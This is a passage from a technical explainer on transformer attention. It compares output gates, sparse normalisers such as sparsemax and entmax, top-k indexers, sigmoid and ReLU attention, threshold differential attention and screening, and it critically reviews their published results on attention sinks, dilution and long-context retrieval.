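At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7, but this gap is not good evidence that gates protect against dilution. At 32,000 tokens, the two models were almost equal before YaRN and 35 points apart after it. The number of keys had not changed, so the gated model's advantage came mainly from being less affected by the change to position encoding and temperature. Qiu and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that ungated models rely on sinks to regulate their attention weights and that the sinks adapt poorly when YaRN changes the scores. The near tie before YaRN also suggests that sinks do little harm within the lengths a model was trained on.

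### What a gate cannot remove

A headwise gate or an extra term in the softmax denominator multiplies every key's contribution by the same factor, so neither can remove one bad key from the mixture. Suppose we add an adversarial key at the capture threshold to the running example. A gate of 0.1 reduces its contribution from 50% to 5% and the relevant key's from 14% to 1.4%, so the adversarial key still contributes 3.5 times as much as the relevant one.

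An elementwise gate is a little more selective because it can suppress some entries of the output and keep others. It helps against a bad key only if that key's value differs from the relevant key's value mainly in the entries the gate suppresses. The gate's factors depend on the current token, and an attacker who knows them could choose a value that passes through.

A gate and a sink protect an idle head differently. With 999 ordinary keys that all score 0 and a sink that scores 12, an adversarial key needs a score of 12.0 to take half the weight, but a score of 20 takes almost all of it. With the same ordinary keys, a gate of 0.05 and no sink, a score of 6.9 is enough to take half the weight, but the head never passes on more than 5% of the adversarial value, however high the score. This limit holds only while the gate stays nearly closed, and the attacker's text may open it by influencing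 the current token through earlier layers.

### Use in Kimi K3

Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, uses output gates at a much larger scale. According to SGLang, a software project for running language models, 24 of the model's 93 layers use softmax attention over the whole context with an output gate. These layers use a version of multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by compressing keys and values. The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that stores the context in a fixed-size state.

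In the model's announcement, Kimi (2026) credits the gated layers with making attention more selective. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports an overall gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over the model's predecessor, but that figure includes the effects of several changes to the architecture, training and data. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the report gives benchmark scores for contexts of up to a million tokens but no measurements of sinks. Kimi K3 therefore shows that output gates are practical in a very large model, but not how much they contribute.

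### SinkProbe: gates in very small models

Rizwan and colleagues developed SinkProbe, a set of measurements of attention sinks, massive activations, and how retrieval depends on the position of the evidence. They applied it to four models of about a million parameters. One used plain softmax attention and one added an elementwise output gate. The other two combined gated softmax layers with a simplified version of Kimi Delta Attention. They trained each eight-layer model to find the value that belonged to a given key in sequences of 96 symbols.

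| Measurement at 96 symbols | Plain softmax | With output gate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first token | 31.6% | 26.1% |
| Largest activation | 74.9 | 36.2 |
| Correct answers | 32.0% | 28.1% |

The gate did not reproduce the effect that Qiu and colleagues found. The small drop in the sink is well within the variation between training runs, since three runs of the plain model gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. The effect was probably absent because the gate never learned to close. Its average factor was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the larger model. Qiu and colleagues also tested a gate that they prevented from closing. Its average factor was similar, at 0.653, and it also left the sink intact, so the two studies agree better than their main results suggest.

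The small models trained for 1,500 steps on about 2.3 million symbols in total, while the larger one trained on 400 billion tokens. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, sinks first appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. If the timing was similar here, the small models stopped training while sinks were still forming, which would help explain why the runs differed so much.

Rizwan and colleagues got a clearer result from a control experiment in which they trained the plain model to predict only the final answer instead of every symbol. The weight on the first token fell to 4.9% (4.6–5.1% over three runs), and the share of correct answers hardly changed. At most positions the head's output no longer affected the training loss, so there was no training pressure to keep it small. In single runs with the full objective, the sink was also weaker when the surrounding symbols were more predictable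 (9.5% compared with 43.8%). Both results fit the view that sinks form when a head must produce an output but has no useful token to attend to.

Rizwan and colleagues conclude that sinks, massive activations and position bias are separate problems. The evidence that the first two are separate is fairly good. The gate halved the largest activation without clearly changing the sink. In the models with linear attention, a different way of combining layers cut the largest activation by 60% while the sink rose slightly.

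The evidence on position is much weaker. In sequences of 768 symbols, the plain model was 15.2 points more accurate when the evidence was in the last quarter than in the first, while the gated model's difference was 0.2 points. Yet the paper describes the gated model as the more biased of the two, because its accuracy rose from about 22% in the first tenth to 50% in the last, compared with 21% to 42% for the plain model. Grouping positions by tenths instead of quarters should not reverse the conclusion, so these differences are probably mostly noise. A model that picked a value from the context at random would score 25%, not far below what either model achieved. The two models with linear attention scored below chance, so their results can't be used to measure position bias.

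Experiments this small can test whether a change in the training objective produces or removes a sink, and they can show that adding a gate is not enough if training leaves it open. They cannot show how well a trained gate works in a large model, or whether its effect lasts to a million tokens. Rizwan and colleagues have published a plan to test Kimi K3 at lengths up to a million tokens, but they had not yet run the test when they published it. Under the plan, they will count the sink as fixed if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention weight at every length, and as not fixed if it gets more than 20% at any length.

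## Giving irrelevant keys exactly zero weight

A headwise output gate cannot remove individual irrelevant keys from the mixture. Removing them requires either a sparse normaliser, which gives low-scoring keys a weight of exactly zero, or a selection step that discards most keys before the softmax. These methods can remove most of the total weight, such as the 71.2% that the 999 irrelevant keys hold in the running example, whereas rounding in ALiBi models removes only negligible weights.

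### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo introduced sparsemax in 2016. It treats a row of scores as a point and projects it onto the probability simplex, which means finding the nearest point whose coordinates are all at least zero and sum to one. With two keys, the simplex is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the nearest point to the scores (6, 0) is (1, 0), so the second key gets zero weight. Softmax weights are always positive, while a projection often lands on the boundary of the simplex, where some weights are zero.

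The projection subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

a_i = max(0, s_i − τ).

The following steps find the threshold that makes the weights sum to one:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. For each k, add up the k highest scores, subtract 1 and divide by k. This is the threshold at which the top k keys would share all the weight.
3. Take the largest k for which the k-th score is still above its threshold.
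4. Subtract that threshold from every score and set negative results to zero.

In the running example, k = 1 gives a threshold of 6 − 1 = 5, which is below the top score of 6. With k = 2 the threshold is 2.5, which is above the second score of 0, and every larger k fails for the same reason. So τ = 5, the relevant key gets a weight of 1, and the other 999 get 0, and this would still hold if a million keys had a score of 0.

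### Entmax, between softmax and sparsemax

Entmax is a family of normalisers with a parameter α greater than 1:

a_i = max(0, (α − 1) s_i − τ)^(1/(α − 1)).

Again, τ makes the weights sum to one. Setting α = 2 gives sparsemax, and entmax approaches softmax as α approaches 1. If we write τ as (α − 1)c − 1, a nonzero weight is (1 + (α − 1)(s_i − c))^(1/(α − 1)), which tends to exp(s_i − c) as α approaches 1.

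Researchers often use α = 1.5, where each weight is the square of s_i / 2 − τ, or zero if that difference is negative. In the running example τ is 2, so the relevant key gets (3 − 2)² = 1 and the others get 0, as with sparsemax.

The two functions differ when scores are close. Since no weight can exceed 1, a key always gets zero weight if its score is at least 1/(α − 1) below the highest score. That gap is 1 for sparsemax, 2 for α = 1.5 and 4 for α = 1.25, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. In the table, one of the 999 irrelevant keys in the running example has a higher score, while the other 998 stay at 0. Each cell gives the relevant key's weight, then the weight of the irrelevant key with the raised score.

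| Rival's score | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22.4%, 22.4% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| 5.5 | 24.5%, 14.9% | 67.4%, 32.6% | 75%, 25% |
| 5 | 26.0%, 9.6% | 83.1%, 16.9% | 100%, 0% |
| 4 | 27.7%, 3.7% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

If ten irrelevant keys score 5, the relevant key gets 14.0% of the weight with softmax, 51.8% with α = 1.5 and 100% with sparsemax. With either of the last two, a wrong key that outscores every other key by a large enough gap gets all the weight.

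### The condition for avoiding dispersion

The dispersion lemma and its extension to other normalisers assume that every key adds a positive amount to the denominator, but under entmax a key that scores below the threshold adds nothing. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that adding a key with a low enough score leaves all the other entmax weights exactly as they were, so the head's output does not change either.

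Sparse normalisers can still disperse attention across many keys. If all n keys have the same score, sparsemax gives each of them a weight of 1/n, just as softmax does. Vasylenko and colleagues measure dispersion as entropy divided by log n, its maximum value. For softmax with bounded scores, this ratio approaches 1 as n grows. For entmax, it stays at or below some β less than 1 if the number of keys with nonzero weight grows no faster than n^β. This bound guarantees little about the weight of any single key. With β = 0.5 and a million keys, 1,000 keys could each have a weight of 0.1%, and those weights would keep falling as the context grew.

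If every competitor's score trails the relevant key's by a fixed margin m, where m is less than 1, sparsemax gives the stronger guarantee that the relevant key's weight is at least m, however many competitors there are. This is because the relevant key either has all the weight or exceeds the weight of each competitor with nonzero weight by m. Among a million keys, a margin of 0.5 therefore guarantees the relevant key at least half the weight with sparsemax, while softmax needs a margin of 13.8. With α = 1.5, the square roots of the nonzero weights differ by m/2, so the relevant key's weight is at least (m/2)² for m up to 2.

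### Entmax with length-adaptive scaling

A threshold can also remove too much. If scores vary like draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest grows like √(log n), and a fixed temperature makes entmax increasingly sharp. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by

δ + β (log n)^γ

before applying entmax, and call the result ASEntmax. They set δ to 1 in their experiments. Each head computes β and γ from the current token's vector. β is always positive, but γ can be negative, in which case the factor falls as the text grows, the opposite of Scalable-Softmax.

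They tested small transformers trained on sequences of 64 symbols, and language models with 420 million parameters trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. Both entmax versions used α = 1.5. The first four rows of the table show the small models, and the last two show the language models.

| Task and test length | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | Entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling values for given keys, 16,384 | 80.2% | 90.6% | 66.8% | 99.0% |
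| Recalling values for given keys, 65,536 | 3.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 95.3% |
| Reversing a sequence, 256 | 0% | 0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
| Sorting a sequence, 256 | 0% | 0% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Simple retrieval test, 16,000 | 0.8% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| Harder retrieval test, 8,000 | 0.0% | 14.8% | 7.2% | 25.4% |

Exact zeros helped with reversing and sorting, where both softmax versions failed completely. They were not enough for recall at 16,384 symbols, where plain entmax did worse than softmax. Scalable-Softmax did best on copying, with 95.8% at 4,096 symbols against 86.6% for ASEntmax. ASEntmax's scaling factor is more flexible than Scalable-Softmax's because it depends on the current token and has a variable exponent. The table contains no softmax model with the same factor, so part of ASEntmax's lead may come from the scaling rather than the zeros.

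On scientific papers of 16,000 tokens, perplexity was 12.71 for softmax, 12.31 for Scalable-Softmax, 10.07 for entmax and 10.01 for ASEntmax. Nearly all of this improvement came from the zero weights, whereas simple retrieval depended far more on the scaling. All four models did about equally well on short texts.

All these models used ALiBi in half their heads and no position encoding in the other half. The threshold turns ALiBi's distance penalty into a hard window. In the steepest head of a 16-head layer, where the penalty grows by about 0.7 per position, an equally good match three or more positions back gets no weight. The heads without position encoding can still retrieve distant tokens.

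### Computing entmax quickly

Standard GPU programs compute softmax attention in small blocks and keep a running total, so they never store the full row of weights. Entmax needs its threshold τ before it can produce any weights. A program can find τ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, because the total weight falls as τ rises, and τ lies between (α − 1)s_max − 1 and (α − 1)s_max, where s_max is the highest score. Ten halvings fix τ to within 0.001, but a simple implementation would go through the whole row each time.

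Gonçalves and colleagues wrote faster GPU programs for α-entmax attention, AdaSplash in 2025 and AdaSplash-2 in 2026. Vasylenko and colleagues used AdaSplash to train their language models. According to *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), choosing α = 1.5 helps because the calculation then needs only linear and quadratic expressions, not exponentials. The AdaSplash programs must still compute every query–key product, which limits how much time the zeros can save.

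### Keeping only the top k keys

Top-k attention keeps the k highest-scoring keys for each query and applies the softmax only to them. In the running example, k = 100 raises the relevant key's weight from 28.8% to 80.3%, and k = 10 raises it to 97.8%, the same as in the ten-key context.

The entropy of top-k attention cannot exceed log k, the value when all k weights are equal, whatever the length of the text. With k = 2,048 the limit is 7.6, compared with 13.8 for softmax over a million keys. If the relevant key is among those selected, a margin of 7.6 is enough to give it half the weight, and a margin of 6 gives it at least 16.5%.

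Selection removes the lowest-scoring irrelevant keys but leaves the highest-scoring ones in place. When ten irrelevant keys have a score of 5, just below the relevant key's, keeping the top 11 keys raises the relevant key's weight only from 14.0% to 21.4%.

### The indexers of DeepSeek and MiniMax

Ranking keys by their true attention scores would save little computation, since it requires every query–key product. Large models instead use an indexer, a small separate component that estimates which keys matter. DeepSeek added one to an existing model through continued training, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes this as the only change to the architecture. For query token t and earlier token s, the indexer computes

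I(t, s) = Σ_j w_j(t) · max(0, q_j(t) · k(s)).

Each indexer head j has its own query q_j(t) and a weight w_j(t) that depends on the current token, and all indexer heads share one key k(s) per token. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but with few heads and 8-bit numbers. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, according to *IndexCache* (2026). Zhipu's GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 use the same mechanism, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). In *DeepSeek-V4*, the indexer chooses among merged entries that each cover several tokens.

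MiniMax selects blocks of 128 tokens, which GPUs can read more efficiently than scattered tokens. Its indexer scores every token, gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token and keeps 16 blocks, again 2,048 tokens in total. One is always the block that contains the current token. Each group of 16 attention heads makes its own selection, whereas all of DeepSeek's heads in a layer share one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports that the method cuts attention computation per token 28-fold at a million tokens and makes generation 7.6 times as fast. The released model, MiniMax-M3, uses it in 57 of its 60 layers, according to Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*.

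### DashAttention: choosing blocks with entmax

Huang and colleagues combine entmax with block selection in three stages:

1. DashAttention summarises each block of 64 tokens as a weighted average of its keys, with weights that the model learns to compute.
2. It scores the summaries against the query and applies entmax with α = 1.5. Blocks with zero weight drop out, so their number varies with the query.
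3. It applies the softmax to the tokens in the remaining blocks, after raising the scores in blocks with high entmax weights and lowering them in the others.

The adjustment in the last stage allows the block selection to be trained directly on the model's prediction error, which is not possible with a top-k choice.

The DashAttention experiments used 8-billion-parameter models adapted to 16,000-token texts, with each sparse method skipping about 75% of the context. On RULER, DashAttention averaged 83.6, compared with 85.3 for full attention. InfLLMv2 and Native Sparse Attention (a 2025 DeepSeek design), which both select a fixed number of blocks, averaged 78.9 and 55.0. Native Sparse Attention was at a disadvantage here because its designers meant it for training from the start, not for adapting a finished model. At 96,000 tokens, with 94% of blocks skipped, DashAttention generated text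 up to 3.36 times as fast as a standard program for full attention.

### Evidence that selection reduces distraction

DeepSeek and MiniMax built their indexers to save computation, so any reduction in distraction would be a side benefit. MiniMax compared models with 109 billion parameters. A model that used selection almost from the start of training scored 84.2 on RULER at 8,000 tokens and 77.5 at 32,000, compared with 79.8 and 75.0 for full attention. A model converted to selection late in training scored 77.2 and 75.7 at the same lengths. After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 at 128,000 tokens and the full-attention model scored 72.0. Selection did little harm and may have helped the model that learned with it, but one training run of each kind is too few to establish a benefit.

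Two other comparisons favour selection. Ram and colleagues found that on eight tasks with structured languages, top-k attention often learned faster than full attention and generalised at least as well. Fixed patterns, such as a window of nearby tokens, did not produce this gain. Ram and colleagues attribute it to the narrower range of scores left after selection. Fu, Wang and Li (2026) note in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* that Native Sparse Attention's developers also reported a higher average than full attention, but caution that selected tokens usually keep their original positions, so long distances can still distort the scores among them.

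Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test by letting models trained with DashAttention attend to the whole context again. The table gives average RULER scores at 16,000 tokens.

| Model size | Full attention throughout | DashAttention throughout | Trained with DashAttention, tested with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.6 | 64.9 | 70.4 |
| 3 billion | 69.2 | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| 8 billion | 85.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |

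Restoring the discarded blocks raised the scores by 3 to 6 points, which suggests that the blocks were not mainly a distraction. Training with selection seems to have taught the models to attend better, while discarding blocks during the test lowered accuracy. The drop was largest where distractors were most similar to the target. On the hardest RULER task of this kind, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86 with DashAttention throughout and 96 with full attention throughout.

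### Failures of sparse weights and selection

A key with zero weight gets no training signal. With sparsemax, if k keys have nonzero weight, a small change in one of their scores changes that key's own weight at the rate 1 − 1/k and each of the others at −1/k. All other rates are zero. When a single key has all the weight, k is 1 and every rate is zero. If that key is the wrong one, the query provides no gradient for correcting the head's scores, though other queries still train the same matrices. A lower α reduces this risk because fewer keys get zero weight. Huang and colleagues raised α gradually from 1.25 to 1.5 during training, which halves how far below the top score a key must be before it is certain to get zero weight.

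With top-k selection, the prediction error cannot train the indexer, because a small change in an index score usually leaves the selection unchanged. DeepSeek and MiniMax instead train their indexers to imitate the main attention's weights. They begin with a period of full attention, but afterwards compare the indexer's scores with those weights only on the selected tokens. If the indexer misses a relevant block, the comparison excludes that block and so does not show the mistake.

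If the selection step misses a key, the main attention cannot recover it, however high its true score. The model keeps all keys in memory and selects again for every new token, so the key may still be selected for a later token. *Multi-layer Indexer* reports that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets, so a key missed in one layer may well be missed in nearby layers too.

A fixed k does not adapt to the number of relevant keys. With k = 2,048, a model leaves out more than half of the relevant tokens when 5,000 matter and includes 2,047 irrelevant ones when only one matters. In Vasylenko and colleagues' recall task, a model limited to 32 keys scored 100% at the training length of 64 but 6.2% at 256, where plain softmax still scored 100%. Entmax and DashAttention don't fix the number of keys, but their thresholds can also exclude relevant keys that score well below the best one.

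The weights sum to one under all these methods, so a head still needs a sink when no key is relevant. Sparsemax makes a sink more effective, because a sink that scores 1 higher than every other key gets all the weight at any sequence length. If a relevant key scores 1 higher than the sink, that key gets all the weight instead.

In MiniMax's models, the indexers learned to select the first block without a rule requiring it. In the two layers examined, every head gave a substantial share of its weight to the first token. Designers can combine selection with the methods for idle heads. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) adds output gates to top-k selection, and *DeepSeek-V4* applies its learned denominator term to the selected entries.

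## Scoring each key on its own, without a shared total

Softmax, entmax and top-k attention divide one unit of weight among the keys. A head can instead compute each key's weight from its own score alone and add up the weighted values. A new key then leaves every other weight unchanged, however high it scores, and when no key is relevant, the head can give all of them very little weight. But the small weights of irrelevant keys still add up, so these designs need another way to limit their sum.

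### Sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention gives key i the weight

a_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i + b))),

which lies between 0 and 1. The bias b is the same for every key. Without it, a score of 0 gives a weight of one half. Since scores start out close to zero, 1,000 keys would begin training with a total weight of about 500, compared with 1 for softmax. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, identified these oversized early outputs as the main obstacle to training. Their remedy is b = −log n, where n is the number of keys. A score of 0 then gives a weight of 1 / (n + 1), almost an equal share.

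With this bias, the weight becomes exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + n). This is the softmax formula with n in place of the sum of the other keys' exponentials. In the running example, the relevant key gets a weight of 0.29, as it does with softmax, and the 999 irrelevant keys get a combined weight of about 1.0. The table compares this bias with one that stays at −log 1,000.

| Keys | Relevant key, b = −log n | All irrelevant keys, b = −log n | Relevant key, fixed b | All irrelevant keys, fixed b |
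|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 10 |

If the bias depends on context length, the relevant key's weight shrinks as the context grows. If the bias is fixed, the relevant key keeps its weight, but the combined weight of the irrelevant keys grows. In both cases, the relevant key has 3–4% of the total weight at 10,000 keys, about the same as with softmax, so scoring keys independently does not prevent dilution.

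Sigmoid attention does prevent a single high-scoring key from reducing the relevant key's weight. Adding a key with a score of 12 to the running example cuts the relevant key's softmax weight from 28.8% to 0.25%. With sigmoid attention, the new key gets a weight of 0.99 and the relevant key's weight stays at 0.29.

Ramapuram and colleagues trained language models with ALiBi and b = −log n, and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks.

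| Parameters | Training length | Extra normalisation | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | No | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | No | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 59.0% | 59.6% |

At 4,096 tokens, training was still slightly unstable with the bias alone, and sigmoid attention matched softmax only with an extra layer that normalises the attention output. That layer restores some competition because it rescales the whole sum, so each value's effect again depends on the others. Most of the vision models needed no bias but relied on LayerScale, a set of learned factors that scale each layer's output. Without LayerScale, they lost 1.0 point of accuracy.

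The same paper bounds how fast the output can change with the input. The bound depends on the average squared length of the token vectors, whereas earlier bounds for softmax depend on the longest vector. The new bound also contains n times the steepest slope of the sigmoid at any score in the input. With b = −log n, the slope peaks at 1/4 when a score equals log n, so one such key among 1,000 raises this factor to 250. The bound therefore guarantees little against an adversarial key, although sigmoid attention was less sensitive than softmax in the paper's measurements.

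### ReLU attention

Sigmoid weights are never exactly zero. ReLU attention gets exact zeros by keeping positive scores and replacing negative ones with zero. Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, used

a_i = max(0, s_i) / n.

In the running example, the relevant key gets 0.006 and the others get nothing. The output is short, but it points exactly in the direction of the relevant value. (Ran-Milo's example of a head that needs no sink uses ReLU weights too.)

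In image classifiers of several sizes, this version approached or matched softmax for the same amount of computation. Wortsman and colleagues also tried replacing ReLU with other functions and dividing by other powers of n. Dividing by roughly n usually worked best, and no function was clearly better than the rest. They did not know why the division helps, but Ramapuram and colleagues suggest that, like their own bias, it keeps the output finite as n grows. Ramapuram and colleagues also found that ReLU attention was unstable in speech recognition.

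The running example favors ReLU because every irrelevant key scores exactly 0. If the irrelevant scores instead vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, about half of them are positive, and ReLU gives the irrelevant keys together 66 times the weight of the relevant key. Softmax gives them only about four times the relevant key's weight, because the exponential magnifies the gap between a score of 6 and a score of 1.

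A trained head can push most irrelevant scores below zero, but some will still exceed any fixed cut-off by chance, and a longer context will contain more of these. If irrelevant scores are normally distributed and the cut-off is four standard deviations above their average, about 0.03 scores exceed it on average in a context with 1,000 irrelevant keys, and about 32 in a context with a million. If the relevant key scores two standard deviations above the cut-off, those 32 keys together receive 3.6 times its weight.

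### A threshold that rises with the context

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, blame this build-up of chance matches for the weak results of ReLU attention on long texts. Their method, TDA, rescales queries and keys to length 1, so their dot product s_i lies between −1 and 1. It then computes

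a_i = max(0, s_i − τ)², with τ = β √(2 log((n + 1) / κ) / d).

Here n counts the tokens up to the current one and d is the number of entries in a key. The experiments set β and κ to 1. The threshold's shape comes from extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples:

1. Similarities between unrelated vectors of length 1 are typically about 1/√d. The proof assumes that they average zero and that large values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√d.
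2. The chance that one irrelevant key exceeds τ is then at most exp(−dτ² / (2σ²)).
3. If β equals σ, this chance is κ / (n + 1).
4. There are at most n irrelevant keys, so the expected number above the threshold is less than κ at any length.

With 64 entries per key, the threshold is 0.27 for ten keys, 0.46 for 1,000 and 0.66 for a million. On average, fewer than one irrelevant key passes in each case. But the higher threshold can also exclude relevant keys. A relevant key with a similarity of 0.6 passes among 1,000 keys but not among a million.

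The guarantee depends on matching β to the noise. If σ is 1.5 times β, the bound rises to 46 false matches among 1,000 keys and more than 2,000 among a million. Huang, Ding and colleagues also checked the assumption about large values in a trained model. In the six layers listed, between 0.03% and 1.8% of raw scores were more than four standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.006% for a normal distribution. Some of these scores may belong to relevant keys, but the excess is large enough that the bound is more useful for explaining the shape of the threshold than for predicting the number of false matches. A direct count in one layer is more reassuring, since the average number of keys above the threshold rose only from 5.1 to 6.9 as the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

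The full method computes two sets of these weights, each from its own queries and keys, and subtracts a fraction of the second set from the first. Differential attention does the same with softmax weights.

The table compares models with 162 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. "Threshold only" leaves out the subtraction. The last four rows are scores on long documents, and higher scores are better.

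| | Softmax | Entmax | Plain ReLU | Threshold only | TDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that are exactly zero | 0% | 43% | 94% | 92% | 99% |
| Validation loss | 3.120 | 3.194 | 3.166 | 3.132 | 3.119 |
| QMSum, meeting summaries | 10.29 | 11.52 | 11.20 | 11.18 | 11.46 |
| SummScreenFD, TV episode summaries | 7.25 | 10.16 | 9.14 | 9.47 | 9.13 |
| GovReport, government report summaries | 3.78 | 4.24 | 4.42 | 5.61 | 5.24 |
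| Qasper, questions on scientific papers | 8.82 | 11.54 | 10.77 | 11.09 | 11.41 |

The threshold lowered the loss compared with plain ReLU attention even though slightly fewer weights were zero, so it seems to help by selecting better keys rather than fewer. TDA and softmax had nearly the same loss. On long documents, TDA beat softmax on all four tasks and entmax on one, but all the scores were low, as expected from such small models.

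TDA also did better at finding planted numbers. In texts of 4,000 tokens, it found a single number in 15% of trials, compared with 6% for softmax. With two planted items, TDA scored 82% and softmax 0%. Strangely, TDA scored much higher with two items than with one, and its two-item score rose from 64% at 1,000 tokens to 82% at 4,000. The results are therefore better evidence that TDA outperforms softmax than of how large the difference is.

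No sink formed at the first token, which received about an equal share of the weight or less. But if no key passes the threshold for any query, the head outputs nothing and its queries and keys get no training signal, so it may never recover. Huang, Ding and colleagues list these dead heads as a limitation, along with the small size of their models.

### Screening

Nakanishi's *Screening Is Enough* also starts from vectors of length 1 but uses a threshold that does not depend on the length of the context. A screening unit, which takes the place of an attention head, works in five steps:

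1. It rescales the query, keys and values to length 1. A value can then no longer contribute more or less because of its length.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives a similarity s between −1 and 1. In units that attend only to nearby tokens, it first rotates two entries of each query and key to encode position.
3. It converts each similarity into a weight, max(0, 1 − (1 − s) / r)². The acceptance width r is a number between 0 and 1 that each unit learns. Any key with a similarity of 1 − r or less gets exactly zero.
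4. It multiplies the weight by a factor that falls smoothly from 1 for the current token to 0 at a learned distance w, the screening window.
5. It adds up the weighted values and shortens the sum from length L to tanh(L), which never exceeds 1. Short sums hardly change.

| Similarity | Weight at r = 0.5 | Weight as r approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
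| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 or less | 0 | 0 |

Suppose r is 0.5, the window is unlimited, and one key has a similarity of 0.9 while the others have 0. The relevant key gets a weight of 0.64 and the output has length 0.56, whether there are ten keys or a million. If no key passes, the output is exactly zero and the unit needs no sink.

Nakanishi calls this property absolute relevance. It requires weights on a fixed, bounded scale that don't depend on competing keys or context length. The weights must also need no adjustment for length and be able to all equal zero at once. Softmax fails because its keys compete. Sigmoid attention fails because its weights are never zero and its bias depends on context length, and TDA fails because its threshold rises with context length. The definition takes the query and key vectors as given, though other tokens can change them through earlier layers. Nakanishi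 suggests that such weights should be easier to interpret but did not test this.

### The Multiscreen models

Multiscreen is a language model whose layers consist of parallel screening units with output gates. Nakanishi trained versions with up to 4 billion parameters on about 275 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, and compared them with ordinary transformers trained on the same data. According to the fitted trends, Multiscreen needs about 30% fewer parameters than a transformer to reach a similar validation loss.

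The difference in retrieval was larger. On ABCDigits, where the model must complete a line such as "L=" with the six-digit number assigned to that letter, a Multiscreen model with 286 million parameters scored 98.3% at the training length. A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 95.2%, although it had the lower validation loss. The gap widened on longer texts, even with YaRN adjusting the transformer to each length. An earlier checkpoint of the same Multiscreen model scored between 98.2% and 99.2% at every length from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens.

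On nine general benchmarks without worked examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter Multiscreen averaged 53.7% and a transformer of the same size averaged 52.4%. Multiscreen scored higher on eight of the nine, but one of these was MMLU, where both models were close to the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 4 points lower on SciQ, a set of science questions. With one training run per model, an average lead of 1.3 points is only modest evidence that Multiscreen is better.

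Multiscreen differs from a transformer in its layer structure as well as its attention weights, and additional normalisation allows a learning rate about 300 times as high, so the saving in parameters cannot be credited to screening alone. The evidence for screening is stronger on retrieval, where it also did best when Nakanishi compared twelve attention mechanisms and kept the rest of the model the same. Removing the output gates from Multiscreen raised the loss from 2.487 to 2.536 but left retrieval nearly perfect.

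Position encoding also matters. Across all lengths tested, average retrieval was 98.8% with the two-entry rotation and 90.7% without position encoding. With ordinary rotary encoding, the model lost most of its ability to retrieve beyond the training length.

Long-range retrieval also relies on making any window longer than the training length unlimited after training, which affects 6% of the units in the largest model. If the windows keep their learned lengths, distant items gradually become harder to find.

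### What a head loses without competition

Lowering every score by the same amount leaves softmax weights unchanged but shrinks weights computed separately for each key. If every score in the running example falls by 6, the relevant key's weight drops from 0.29 to 0.001 with sigmoid attention and b = −log n, and a method with a threshold may exclude the key. This could matter when a question and its evidence use different words, because even the best match in the context may have a low score. ABCDigits does not test this because its prompt repeats the letter from the target line, and the planted-number test for TDA likewise repeats the phrase "pass key".

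The size of the output also varies with the number of matches. Ten identical matches give the same softmax output as one, because the head averages them. Without a shared total, their sum is ten times as long as the output for one match. A head could use this difference to count matches, but it can also give later layers much larger vectors than they received in training. Nakanishi trained a Multiscreen model without the final shortening step. With unlimited windows, the model retrieved well at lengths somewhat beyond those used in training, but at greater lengths it failed wherever the target was placed. Its perplexity also rose sharply on the longest texts.

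Limiting the length of the sum makes keys compete again when many of them match. Suppose a relevant key has a weight of 0.64, and ten adversarial keys each have a weight of 1 and share a value perpendicular to the relevant one. The sum has a length of about 10, which the last step cuts to 1, so the relevant value's contribution falls from 0.56 to 0.06. A single such adversarial key would reduce it only to 0.45.

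A fixed threshold must also work for every context. Multiscreen's queries and keys have 16 entries, and about 2% of random pairs have a similarity above 0.5. With r = 0.5, about 20 of 1,000 random keys would pass, and about 20,000 of a million. In the largest model, the learned widths are often close to 1, which lets through nearly half of all random keys. Multiscreen's results on long texts therefore suggest that training moves irrelevant keys away from the queries. Most units also have limited windows. Either safeguard may fail on text unlike the training data.

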